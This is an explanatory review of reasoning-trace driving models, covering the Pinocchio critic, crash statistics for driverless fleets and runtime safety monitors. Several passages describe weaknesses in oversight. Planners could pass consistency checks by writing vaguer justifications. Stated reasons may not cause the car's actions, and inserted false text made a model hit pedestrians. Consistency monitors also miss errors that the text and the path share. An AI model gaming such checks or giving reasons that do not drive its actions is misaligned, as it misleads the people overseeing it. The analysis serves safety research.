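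Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a critic that grades each step their planner takes from the image to the path. The planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, a meta-action, and then the positions along the path. Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, makes five checks on this sequence.

The researchers used Gemini to label 40,000 examples for training the critic. To test Gemini, they had four people label 100 traces. The table compares Gemini's labels with the majority human label, excluding traces on which the people split evenly. The last column gives the critic's accuracy on 250 examples not used in training, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

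| Check | Gemini agrees with most people | κ | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene description fits the image | 87% | 0.68 | 81% |
| The scene supports the justification | 87% | 0.52 | 78% |
| The meta-action follows from the justification | 95% | 0.83 | 94% |
| The path carries out the meta-action | 88% | 0.73 | 88% |
| The path does what the justification describes | 88% | 0.74 | 90% |

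The first two rows have the same raw agreement but quite different values of κ, so a figure like 92% is hard to interpret alone. Human annotators also disagreed with each other about whether the description fitted the image. One annotator's κ with the other three was only about 0.26, while those three had values of 0.64 to 0.73 among themselves.

Another problem with the second check is that Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and disregard the scene description. A justification that contradicted the model's own description could therefore pass if the image supported it.

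A quarter of the 40,000 examples came from Gemini's annotations of recorded drives and a quarter from the planner's own output. For another quarter, the researchers replaced one part of a trace, or its path, with the corresponding part from a different scene. For the last quarter, they had Gemini introduce subtler errors, such as describing a crossing vehicle as parked while the justification still called for yielding.

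During reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the probability cₑ that each check e passes. The reward is

r = Σ log cₑ

Taking logarithms means that a single bad step lowers the reward sharply. Five checks with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of −0.53. Four at 0.99 and one at 0.05 give −3.04, even though the average probability is still about 0.8. A good description of the scene therefore can't offset a contradiction between the planner's text and its path.

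### What the training changed

Foutter and colleagues trained several planners from the same starting point on about 100,000 American driving scenes, then tested them on about 20,000 German ones. Gemini judged whether each output passed all the checks.

| Reward | ADE | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Path accuracy and effect of swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
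| Score from a judge with a reference trace | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's summary gives these gains as 4% over the reference-based judge and 18% over training for path accuracy alone, but the figures are percentage points. They measure consistency, which does not prove that the text affects the path. Training with Pinocchio made the path error nearly 4% larger than training for path accuracy alone did.

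The reference-based judge, modelled on the one in *Alpamayo-R1*, did better on the two checks that involve the scene, while Pinocchio did better on the two that compare the path with the text. Each planner improved most on the checks for which its reward was most informative.

Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and then graded the finished planners, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to Gemini's tendencies. Gemini's instructions also let a justification pass the final check if it makes no specific claim about how the car will move, such as "The car continues with due care", which would fit almost any path. Planners could therefore score better by writing vaguer justifications. To rule this out, someone would have to measure whether the justifications became vaguer during training.

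The reward based on swapped reasoning comes closest to an intervention. It is higher when the planner gives its own path a higher probability after its own reasoning than after reasoning taken from a different manoeuvre. Training with it barely changed the share of outputs that passed the checks. The text may have had no more influence on the path than before, or it may have had more influence without the explanations becoming more consistent. Consistency grades can't distinguish between these possibilities.

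The researchers also tested the planners on their 66 scenes with artificial hazards. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave a suitable explanation and a suitable, matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance.

The difference was larger for the paths alone. The Pinocchio planner's path responded suitably to the hazard in 21 scenes, compared with 10 for Alpamayo 1.5, but those two models differ in much more than their rewards. The planner trained only for path accuracy, which had the same starting point as the Pinocchio planner, responded suitably in 16. All of these tests were open-loop.

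### Why consistency is not enough

Foutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a faithful trace must pass all five checks. They write R = 1 for a check that passes and R = 0 for one that fails, and multiply the results:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

F is 1 only if every check passes. If a planner is faithful in the strict sense, it produces each stage from the previous one alone: the description from the image, the justification from the description, the meta-action from the justification, and the path from the meta-action. A perfect judge will find each stage consistent with the one before it, so the first four checks pass. The fifth check compares the path with the justification, two stages back. The justification can affect the path only through the meta-action, so the path must also be consistent with the justification. The fifth check therefore passes too, and F is 1.

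The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, but Pinocchio makes some. It also assumes that each stage agrees in meaning with the stage that produced it. A planner that steered right whenever it wrote "left" would violate this second assumption, because its text would fail the check even though it caused the path. Something similar happened with ORION in CARLA, where inserted text changed the path but the text's meaning seemed to make no difference.

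The reverse doesn't hold, because a planner can pass every check without using its text. In the junction example, the car faces a red light and a braking van ahead. In the training data, the vehicle in front nearly always braked when the light was red, and the network learned to brake in response to brake lights. Before the planner writes a word, its internal state determines that the car will stop. The planner then describes the van and the red light, writes that the car must stop for the light, chooses "stop" as the meta-action, and plans a path that stops.

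All five checks pass, but the car would still stop if an engineer replaced the text with "the light is green, so continue". If it later reached a red light with no vehicle in front, it might drive straight through, even though for months its traces had given red lights as the reason it stopped. The checks could flag a mismatch between the text and the path only at that junction.

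## What public roads have shown so far

Public roads eventually produce the situations that tests leave out, such as a red light with no other car in sight. By late 2026, driverless cars had covered hundreds of millions of miles. But the companies with the longest driverless records have not shown that their cars write out their reasoning, and most cars that do write it out have a human driver at the wheel.

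### Which cars reason in words

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that NVIDIA's reasoning model drove successfully on city streets and took 99 milliseconds per plan in the car. This shows that a model can write its reasons and still plan fast enough to drive in traffic. The paper's measured gains over a model that writes no reasons come from recorded drives and simulation, so the road test adds no evidence that reasoning made the driving safer.

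Mercedes sells a city driving system that it developed with NVIDIA. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (October 2026) that the system had launched in China and North America and would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

NVIDIA said in January 2026 that the Mercedes CLA would be the first passenger car with Alpamayo, but that name covers more than the research models. The commercial product, Alpamayo Stack, combines what NVIDIA calls "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). A car could run this product without its planner using any written reasoning, so we can't tell from the name whether a Mercedes writes a reasoning trace as it drives.

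The largest announced project is from Bolt, a ride-hailing company that plans to run at least 25,000 driverless Lucid cars in Europe on Alpamayo Stack. It intends to start in Madrid in 2027 with cars that at first collect data and carry no riders, a stage that itself needs regulatory approval. According to Lambert, Bolt hasn't said which Lucid model it will use there.

Other European projects are also at an early stage. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Volvo will use Alpamayo Stack in future cars. It also describes a Volkswagen van built on Hyperion, NVIDIA's set of computers and sensors. Hyperion can run different companies' driving software, so a vehicle with NVIDIA's hardware doesn't necessarily have NVIDIA's reasoning model. In October 2026, Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* noted that none of the projects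 NVIDIA had presented was yet a full commercial service on public roads.

Li Auto went further with written reasoning in customers' cars. It began delivering its VLA in 2025, and the car shows the model's reasoning on a screen while the driver supervises. Drivers can see from the display that the system produces text, but not whether the text affects the car's path. XPeng's X-Mind and Huawei's system don't reason in sentences.

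Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system. The company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that its driving network could produce explanations in words as well as actions, but customers' cars may not generate an explanation before each plan. The British company Wayve tested Lingo-2, a model that drives and comments on its driving, on public roads in 2024. Lingo-2 was a research model, so the software Wayve supplies to carmakers may work differently.

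Waymo, which runs the largest driverless service in the United States, published EMMA as research. In December 2025, Waymo said its working system has a fast route for sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. It is unclear from this description whether Waymo's cars write sentences, because the slower model could pass its results to the planner as numbers.

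| System | Human driver | Status in late 2026 | Does it reason in words while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | Research test | Tested on city streets | Yes |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | Yes | On the road in China and North America | Not established |
| Bolt's Lucid robotaxis | None planned in service | Data collection planned for 2027 | "Reasoning AI" announced |
| Li Auto's VLA | Yes | In customers' cars | Yes, with text on a screen |
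| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Yes | In customers' cars | Not established |
| Wayve's Lingo-2 | Research test | Tested in 2024 | Yes |
| Waymo | No | Commercial service | Not established |

### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo is the only company in the table with enough published driverless mileage for a useful comparison with human drivers. Two recent analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash.

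Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, excluding motorways, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities. It is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo must report even a scraped bumper, which most people would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's incident count.

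| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any injury reported | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Waymo's rate compared with humans' | 82% lower | 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60–75%) |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 58. Its cars were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

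The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human drivers chosen for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which raises the police count by about half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Even compared with their lower figure, Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower.

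The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, though that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the study's crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because the study's overall crash rate includes crashes without injuries. Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating the average driver doesn't make a car safe, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

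Neither analysis separates driving with written reasoning from driving without it. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, and its cars differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. They carry lidar and radar, follow detailed maps and can ask a remote worker for information about a confusing scene. A self-driving car can also achieve a low crash rate without written reasoning from a language model. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd, published seven years before EMMA, found that the cars in Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

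For other driverless fleets, researchers often can't calculate a crash rate. Companies in the United States must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former General Motors subsidiary, that were possibly serious enough to report to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, researchers can't tell whether those 41 crashes are a better or worse record than Waymo's 64.

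### Recalls and investigations

Individual incidents can show weaknesses that an average hides. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later began investigating a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

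Crash statistics leave out some driving failures. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies seldom have to report such delays to the federal government because they involve no collision. A study of reasoning that counted only crashes would miss these delays, even though reasoning should help with decisions like when to make way for an ambulance.

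A written trace might help investigators work out why self-driving cars drove past school buses with flashing lights. They could start with the car's perception if the trace included the bus but not its lights, or with the car's decision if the trace included the lights and the written plan was still to drive past.

Investigators can sometimes find the cause of a crash without written reasoning. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the NTSB found from the car's logs that the software had kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Those logs came directly from the part of the software that made the error. A language model's account of the same scene would be easier to read, but it could leave out the changes in classification.

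### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most, and they are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to measure them. Suppose that a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse than λ, the chance of such a clean record at that rate must be no more than 5%. This gives

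n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

To show that it matches human drivers at a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. The American rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year. At that lower rate, the fleet would need 294 million miles without a death.

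The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, but the full-year rate may be higher. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the American transport research group TRIP, puts it at 1.10, which would make the requirement 272 million miles.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. At the rate of 1.02, a fleet with one death would need 465 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with two would need 617 million. This holds even if another driver caused the deaths, because the national rate also counts deaths regardless of fault.

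Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the lowest of these totals, but the company doesn't publish a separate result for deaths. It says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. The national death rate would also be a poor comparison for Waymo's city driving, because it includes motorways and country roads, as well as motorcyclists, who account for 16% of deaths according to TRIP.

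The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. On city streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a two-car collision with one death counts twice. To show that its rate is lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

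Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, and a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have had none about a third of the time.

### Why two versions are harder to compare

Researchers know the human crash rate very precisely, because people drive so many miles. When they compare two versions of a driving system, both rates are uncertain, and the difference between them is usually much smaller than the gap between Waymo and human drivers. For two versions with crash rates λ₁ and λ₂, the number of miles that each must drive is about

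n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The constants are based on the same chances of error as the calculation for simulated scenes. The table shows how many miles each version would need to drive if reasoning cut the rate by a fifth or by half.

| Event | Starting rate per million miles | To detect a 20% cut | To detect a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, at the national rate | 0.0102 | 34.6 billion | 4.6 billion |
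| Airbag deployment in any vehicle, at Waymo's rate | 0.29 | 1.2 billion | 162 million |
| Crash with an injury, at Waymo's rate | 0.67 | 527 million | 70 million |
| Police-reportable crash, at Waymo's 2021–2024 rate | 1.28 | 276 million | 37 million |

Detecting a 20% cut in deaths would require each version to drive more than 120 times as far as Waymo's whole fleet had by June 2026. Injury crashes are a more practical measure, but each version would still have to drive nearly twice Waymo's total distance.

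The comparison could require even more miles, because reasoning is supposed to help mainly in unusual scenes. If a fifth of injury crashes happened in those scenes and reasoning prevented half of those crashes, the overall injury-crash rate would fall by 10%. Detecting that drop would take about 2.2 billion miles per version.

Many of the remaining crashes may also be beyond the software's control. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Better written reasoning about the road ahead won't do much to keep a stopped car from being hit from behind.

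According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but this doesn't establish that newer software made the cars safer. The rates are based on 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. Waymo also drove far more miles in 2024 and in a different mix of cities, so even a clear fall might not have come from the software.

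### Running a second version silently

A company can learn something about reasoning before letting it affect the car. In shadow mode, one version of the driving software controls the car while another receives the same sensor data and plans a path that never reaches the controls. Both versions face the same traffic and weather, and researchers need to examine only the moments when their plans differ.

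Alpamayo's design allows an especially close comparison because its action expert can plan both with and without the trace. If the car logged both paths, engineers would have a record of every moment when the trace changed the plan. Reviewers could then judge which path was safer without knowing which one used the trace. The two paths would probably match on most miles, so engineers could learn more from a few hundred clear disagreements than from a million miles without any.

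This comparison measures only the effect of reading the text. To measure the effect of including reasons in the training data, the company would have to run a second model trained on the same drives without them, and the car would need enough computing power for both.

Silent running is also an open-loop test, with the same weaknesses as tests on recorded drives. It is therefore good at finding disagreements but poor at showing what would have happened if the silent system had been driving.

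### Switching the reasoning on and off

To measure consequences, a company would have to let the versions drive. It could release them in stages, starting with safety drivers on a few routes, and assign a version to each trip at random. An ordinary update reaches the whole fleet at once, so its effects can be confused with those of a change of season or a new district. Random assignment would help separate them. If each car switched versions between trips, differences between individual cars would also even out.

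The two-part comparison in the TacitVLA study suggests a test using four versions of a model that share the same size, sensors and recorded drives. This would be better than turning off the text in a model that normally reads it, since that model never learned to drive without it.

| Version | Trained on traces | Writes before planning | Planner reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | No | No | No |
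| Trained, silent | Yes | No | No |
| Written, unread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written and read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing "path only" with "trained, silent" would show how much learning to explain improves the model's driving. If the planner in "written, unread" had to wait for the text to finish, comparing that version with "trained, silent" would show how much the delay harms driving, and comparing it with "written and read" would show whether reading the text helps.

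Testing four versions takes a lot of driving, so the researchers would have to count events more common than crashes, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking over. If takeovers happened once every 1,000 miles, then by the same formula each version would need only about 353,000 miles to detect a 20% drop in takeovers. Each version would need more miles if a few difficult junctions caused most of the takeovers.

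Takeovers are a useful measure only if they predict crashes. Text on a screen could also make safety drivers slower to step in, and the reasoning version would then have fewer takeovers without being safer. The trial should therefore hide the text from safety drivers.

Some models, such as Alpamayo 2 Edge, write a trace only in complicated scenes, so comparing miles with a trace to miles without one would also be misleading. The miles with a trace would almost certainly have more hard braking because the road is more difficult there. A fair comparison would randomly assign whole trips to a version with written reasoning or one without, and would include the routine stretches where neither version writes anything.

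### Replaying incidents

After a crash or a takeover, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back into the model, starting a few seconds before the mistake. They can remove, reword or correct the written reasoning and check whether the planned path changes. If a car drove past a stopped school bus, for example, they could insert a sentence saying that the bus has its stop lights on. If the model then planned to stop, the original text would plausibly have contributed to the mistake. If it still planned to drive past, they would have to look for another cause.

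One replay isn't enough, because Alpamayo starts each path from random numbers. Engineers would need to repeat the scene many times, or have the car store the original random numbers along with the images, the trace and the software version. Once the replayed car leaves its recorded path, they would also need a simulator to work out what would have happened next.

Replaying past incidents can make a new version look much better than it is. Suppose two equally safe versions each fail in 10 out of 1,000 difficult scenes, with only 2 failed scenes in common. The company has been driving with the first version, so its incident file contains that version's 10 failures. In a replay, the second version avoids 8 of them. The company might announce an 80% reduction in failures, although the second version would have failed in 8 other scenes that the first handled well.

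A fair replay would therefore include difficult scenes that ended safely, chosen before anyone knew how either version performed on them. It would also include incidents from cars running each version. Adding those scenes would reveal the second version's 8 new failures, which offset the 8 it avoided, so the replay would no longer show an improvement.

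## Safeguards in the car and the argument for approval

A company that has tested a reasoning model in simulators and on the road still has to persuade a regulator that the car is ready. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), by Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that also comments on its driving. The main claim, that SimLingo is safe enough to use, is supported by narrower claims, such as that the model rejects dangerous instructions from a passenger. The paper divides these by situation (at a junction, while overtaking, while reversing) until a test result can support each one. The stated use is driving in the CARLA simulator, so the argument would need new evidence before it could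 apply to real streets.

That safety case covers what people tell the car. Text that the car writes needs a separate argument, and what the developer has to prove depends on what the text is for.

| Role of the text | Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training aid only | The model drives safely without writing anything | Driving tests of the exact version in the car, with writing switched off | Failures in those tests, or an update that nobody retested |
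| Message to passengers | Nobody acts less safely because of the text | Trials in which people get correct text, false text or none | Slower takeovers, or riders stepping into traffic, after false text |
| Incident record | The record is complete and unaltered, and the stated reason affected the path | Stored images, text and random numbers; replays with the reason changed | Missing text, or a path that stays the same when the reason changes |
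| Input to a monitor | The monitor stops enough dangerous plans in time, and its false alarms do less harm than it prevents | Detection and false-alarm rates on new drives, timed on the car's own computer | Errors that the text and path share; frequent needless braking |
| Input to control | True text improves the path, and false text can't make it dangerous | Closed-loop tests with true, false and missing text | False text that overrides braking |

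The argument for approval is simplest when the developer uses written reasoning only in training. The car writes nothing on the road, so the developer only has to show that the finished model drives safely, not that any explanation is true or that reasoning caused the improvement.

The evidence for messages to passengers has to cover how people respond to them. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues write that explanations increase passengers' sense of safety, but feeling safer in a supervised car could make a driver slower to step in. Researchers could test this on a track by displaying "slowing for the van" while the car keeps its speed, then measuring how much later drivers brake than they do with a blank screen. Riders in a driverless car can't brake, so a trial might instead measure how often they open a door into traffic after a false message that the road is clear.

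An incident record depends most on faithfulness, because investigators will use the stated reason to decide what to fix. It also has to meet the usual requirements for any recorder. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, lists protection against tampering and a secure, standard way for authorised people to retrieve the data.

When the text feeds into control, the safety case has to cover false text as well as true text. In the CARLA experiments, false text led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit pedestrians. That result would defeat the claim in the last row unless the developer could show that a separate safeguard would still brake.

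### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

Researchers have built and tested monitors that check whether a car's planned path matches the model's written reasoning. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, and the model writes, "Stop for the pedestrian crossing ahead." The monitor does nothing if the planned path also stops the car, but it should reject the path and brake if the path carries on.

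This works only if the text is right. Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that the reliability of Alpamayo 1.5's traces depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Forty of the 52 traces about following a vehicle were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about lane changes and 3 of the 8 about yielding were. Yielding is the closest of these manoeuvres to the pedestrian case, though eight traces is a very small sample.

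The monitor then has to detect that the path doesn't match the text. The Virginia researchers built three kinds of monitor. The simplest turns the text and the path into labels, such as "stop", and compares them. The second gives a language model the text and the path's positions, speeds and accelerations, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The third adds the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map, so that following a bend doesn't look like changing lanes.

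The researchers tested these on 100 reliable traces. People had judged that 26 of the paths didn't match the text and, separately, that 9 were unsafe. The last two rows of the table show monitors that don't use the text. One raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds, and the other when the camera images look unusual.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching paths flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
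|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 |
| Two-second distance | – | – | 4 | 33 |
| Unusual images | – | – | 3 | 16 |

Adding the lane position helped a great deal, but it doesn't solve every problem with checking a stop for a pedestrian. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rejected one correct "stop" because the nearly stationary car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. More seriously, none of the monitors that compare the text with the path receives the pedestrian's position, so they can confirm that the path comes to a stop but not that it stops short of the pedestrian.

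The alarm also has to come in time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 6.2 metres, or 0.45 seconds, before it must start braking. Alpamayo 2 Edge takes up to 0.19 seconds to produce its plan, leaving as little as 0.26 seconds for the monitor and the brakes. The researchers queried Opus 5.5 over the internet, which a car can't depend on in an emergency, and ran the small Qwen model on a data-centre graphics card.

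False alarms also limit how useful a monitor can be. The best monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe paths, a rate too high for passengers to accept. The rate on ordinary roads may be much lower, but a car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. Even one false alarm per 1,000 plans would mean 36 an hour, and each could lead to a lorry hitting the car from behind. The developer could reduce this risk by making the car wait for three alarms in a row before it reacts, but that would add 0.2 seconds, which is most of the time left to respond to the pedestrian.

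The claim fails if the model never detects a pedestrian. The text then describes a clear road and the path continues, so the two match and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose a model makes 100 plans that would hit someone. In 70 of them it missed the person, and in the other 30 the text includes a stop but the path doesn't. A monitor that catches 21 of every 26 mismatches would catch about 24 of those 30, or about 24% of all the dangerous plans.

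The Virginia results don't show how large that gap is, because the researchers tested their monitors only on reliable traces. Of the 17 unsafe paths in their full set, 8 had unreliable traces, so the test didn't include them. The researchers conclude that a consistency check is not a complete safety monitor.

The developer could still make the narrower claim that the monitor brakes when the model writes "stop" but plans to go. The safety case would then need a second safeguard, with its own evidence, for pedestrians who appear in neither the text nor the plan.

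This role also conflicts with using the text as an incident record. If the text fully determined the path, it would be an excellent record of why the car acted, but the two would almost never disagree, so a consistency monitor would rarely detect a problem. Training a model to make its path match its text therefore removes some dangerous mismatches but also makes the monitor less likely to detect when the text is wrong.

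### Checking the planned path directly

Software can check a planned path for collisions without using the written reasoning. It places the outline of the car at each position along the path, adds a margin, and compares that area with the areas other road users are likely to occupy at that moment. If they overlap, it rejects the path. For the pedestrian, it would use a position measured by lidar or radar and a range of walking speeds.

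Engineers can also set minimum distances by formula. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, gives the shortest safe gap behind another vehicle as

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the car's speed, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's reaction time. The car's acceleration during that time is at most a, and it then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than b₂. With both vehicles at 50 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b₁ and b₂, the gap must be at least 23 metres. A path that brings the car closer than the minimum gap fails the check, whatever reasoning the model writes for it.

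A road-boundary check similarly tests whether every corner of the car stays inside the drivable area at every position along the path. That area may come from a map, which roadworks can make out of date overnight, or from a separate program that finds kerbs and lane markings.

Checks of this kind can miss errors in how the car interprets a scene. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that existing methods work on distances and speeds and aren't designed to detect a misread direction or an invented object. A car could drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anything or leaving the road, and so pass both checks.

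The car needs a fallback for when a plan fails. A long-established arrangement called Simplex pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers can analyse more thoroughly. The complex controller drives while its plans stay within set limits, and the simple one takes over when they don't. *Causal Scene Narration* applies this arrangement to the meaning of the car's actions by checking whether it is heading the wrong way as it approaches a junction. In a car with a reasoning model, the simple controller could be a conventional planner that follows the lane, keeps its distance and brakes for anything in the way. It would handle unusual scenes less well than the reasoning model is meant to, but it would only have to get the car through the next few seconds.

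A plan can be safe for those few seconds and still cause a problem later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts what the vehicle will still be able to do after a command, and rejects the command if it would leave the vehicle unable to finish its task. For example, a car might stay safely in the left lane until it can no longer reach its exit. When the researchers injected faulty commands in a highway simulator, conventional safety checks didn't detect these problems. The new monitor helped, though the results also depended on having a good fallback.

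The last resort is a minimum-risk stop, in which the car abandons the trip and stops somewhere reasonably safe. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the new UN rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, some systems rely on a "fallback user" who takes over on request. If that person doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe, controlled state. Systems without a fallback user have to handle every such situation alone. A car that stops in a tunnel or in front of an ambulance creates a new danger, so the safety case has to cover where the car stops as well as whether it can.

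### AlpaSafe and the choice among eight paths

A safeguard can choose among several paths instead of rejecting a single one. By default, Alpamayo 1.5's driving software uses the first path the model generates. In *AlpaSafe* (2026), Wang, Guo and Shi of the University of Delaware trained a small network to choose among eight paths.

Before Alpamayo 1.5 writes any reasoning, it processes its images and instructions and computes a list of 4,096 numbers for the last input token. The selector combines this list with each path and estimates how good the path is relative to the other seven, its risk of a collision and its risk of leaving the road. It discards any path if another is no worse on either risk and better on at least one. It then picks the path with the highest estimated quality from those that remain, usually about two.

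To train and test the selector, the researchers took three moments in each of 525 AlpaSim scenes and ran all eight paths from each moment, for a total of 12,600 runs. They tested it only on scenes it hadn't trained on. They also trained a version that received zeros instead of information about the scene.

| How the path was chosen | Collision at fault or off the road | Average simulator score |
|---|---|---|
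| First path (the default) | 6.41% | 0.5635 |
| At random | 6.10% | 0.5660 |
| Selector without scene information | 5.65% | 0.5710 |
| AlpaSafe | 4.93% | 0.5734 |

Over 1,575 decisions, AlpaSafe's choices led to about 78 failures, compared with 101 for the default. About half of this improvement remained when the selector had no information about the scene, so it had partly learned that some path shapes tend to lead to failures. Choosing among the eight paths takes 0.75 milliseconds, while simulating them one after another would take almost 15 minutes.

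A perfect selector would have scored 0.6246 with the same paths, and AlpaSafe closed only about a sixth of the gap between the default score and that one. AlpaSafe also has to choose one of the eight paths even if all of them are dangerous, so a car would need a separate rule for when to stop.

Wang and colleagues call their results exploratory because they chose the selection rule after studying outcomes on the same scenes. They also did not test a car that uses the selector repeatedly during a drive. The lower failure rate is encouraging, but a safety case would need the same result on new scenes with the selector running throughout.

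### When a check shares the model's perception

AlpaSafe gets its information about the scene from the model that planned the paths. If Alpamayo 1.5 fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, the 4,096 numbers may contain no sign of the pedestrian either. All eight paths could then run through the spot where the pedestrian is, and the selector could rate them low risk.

The chance that both the planner and the check miss someone is

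P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(check misses | planner misses)

Suppose that the planner misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the check, tested alone, misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100,000. If the check fails in half of the cases where the planner fails, they both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 2,000, which is fifty times as often. The check's overall error rate can be the same either way, so a developer has to test it on the cases the planner got wrong.

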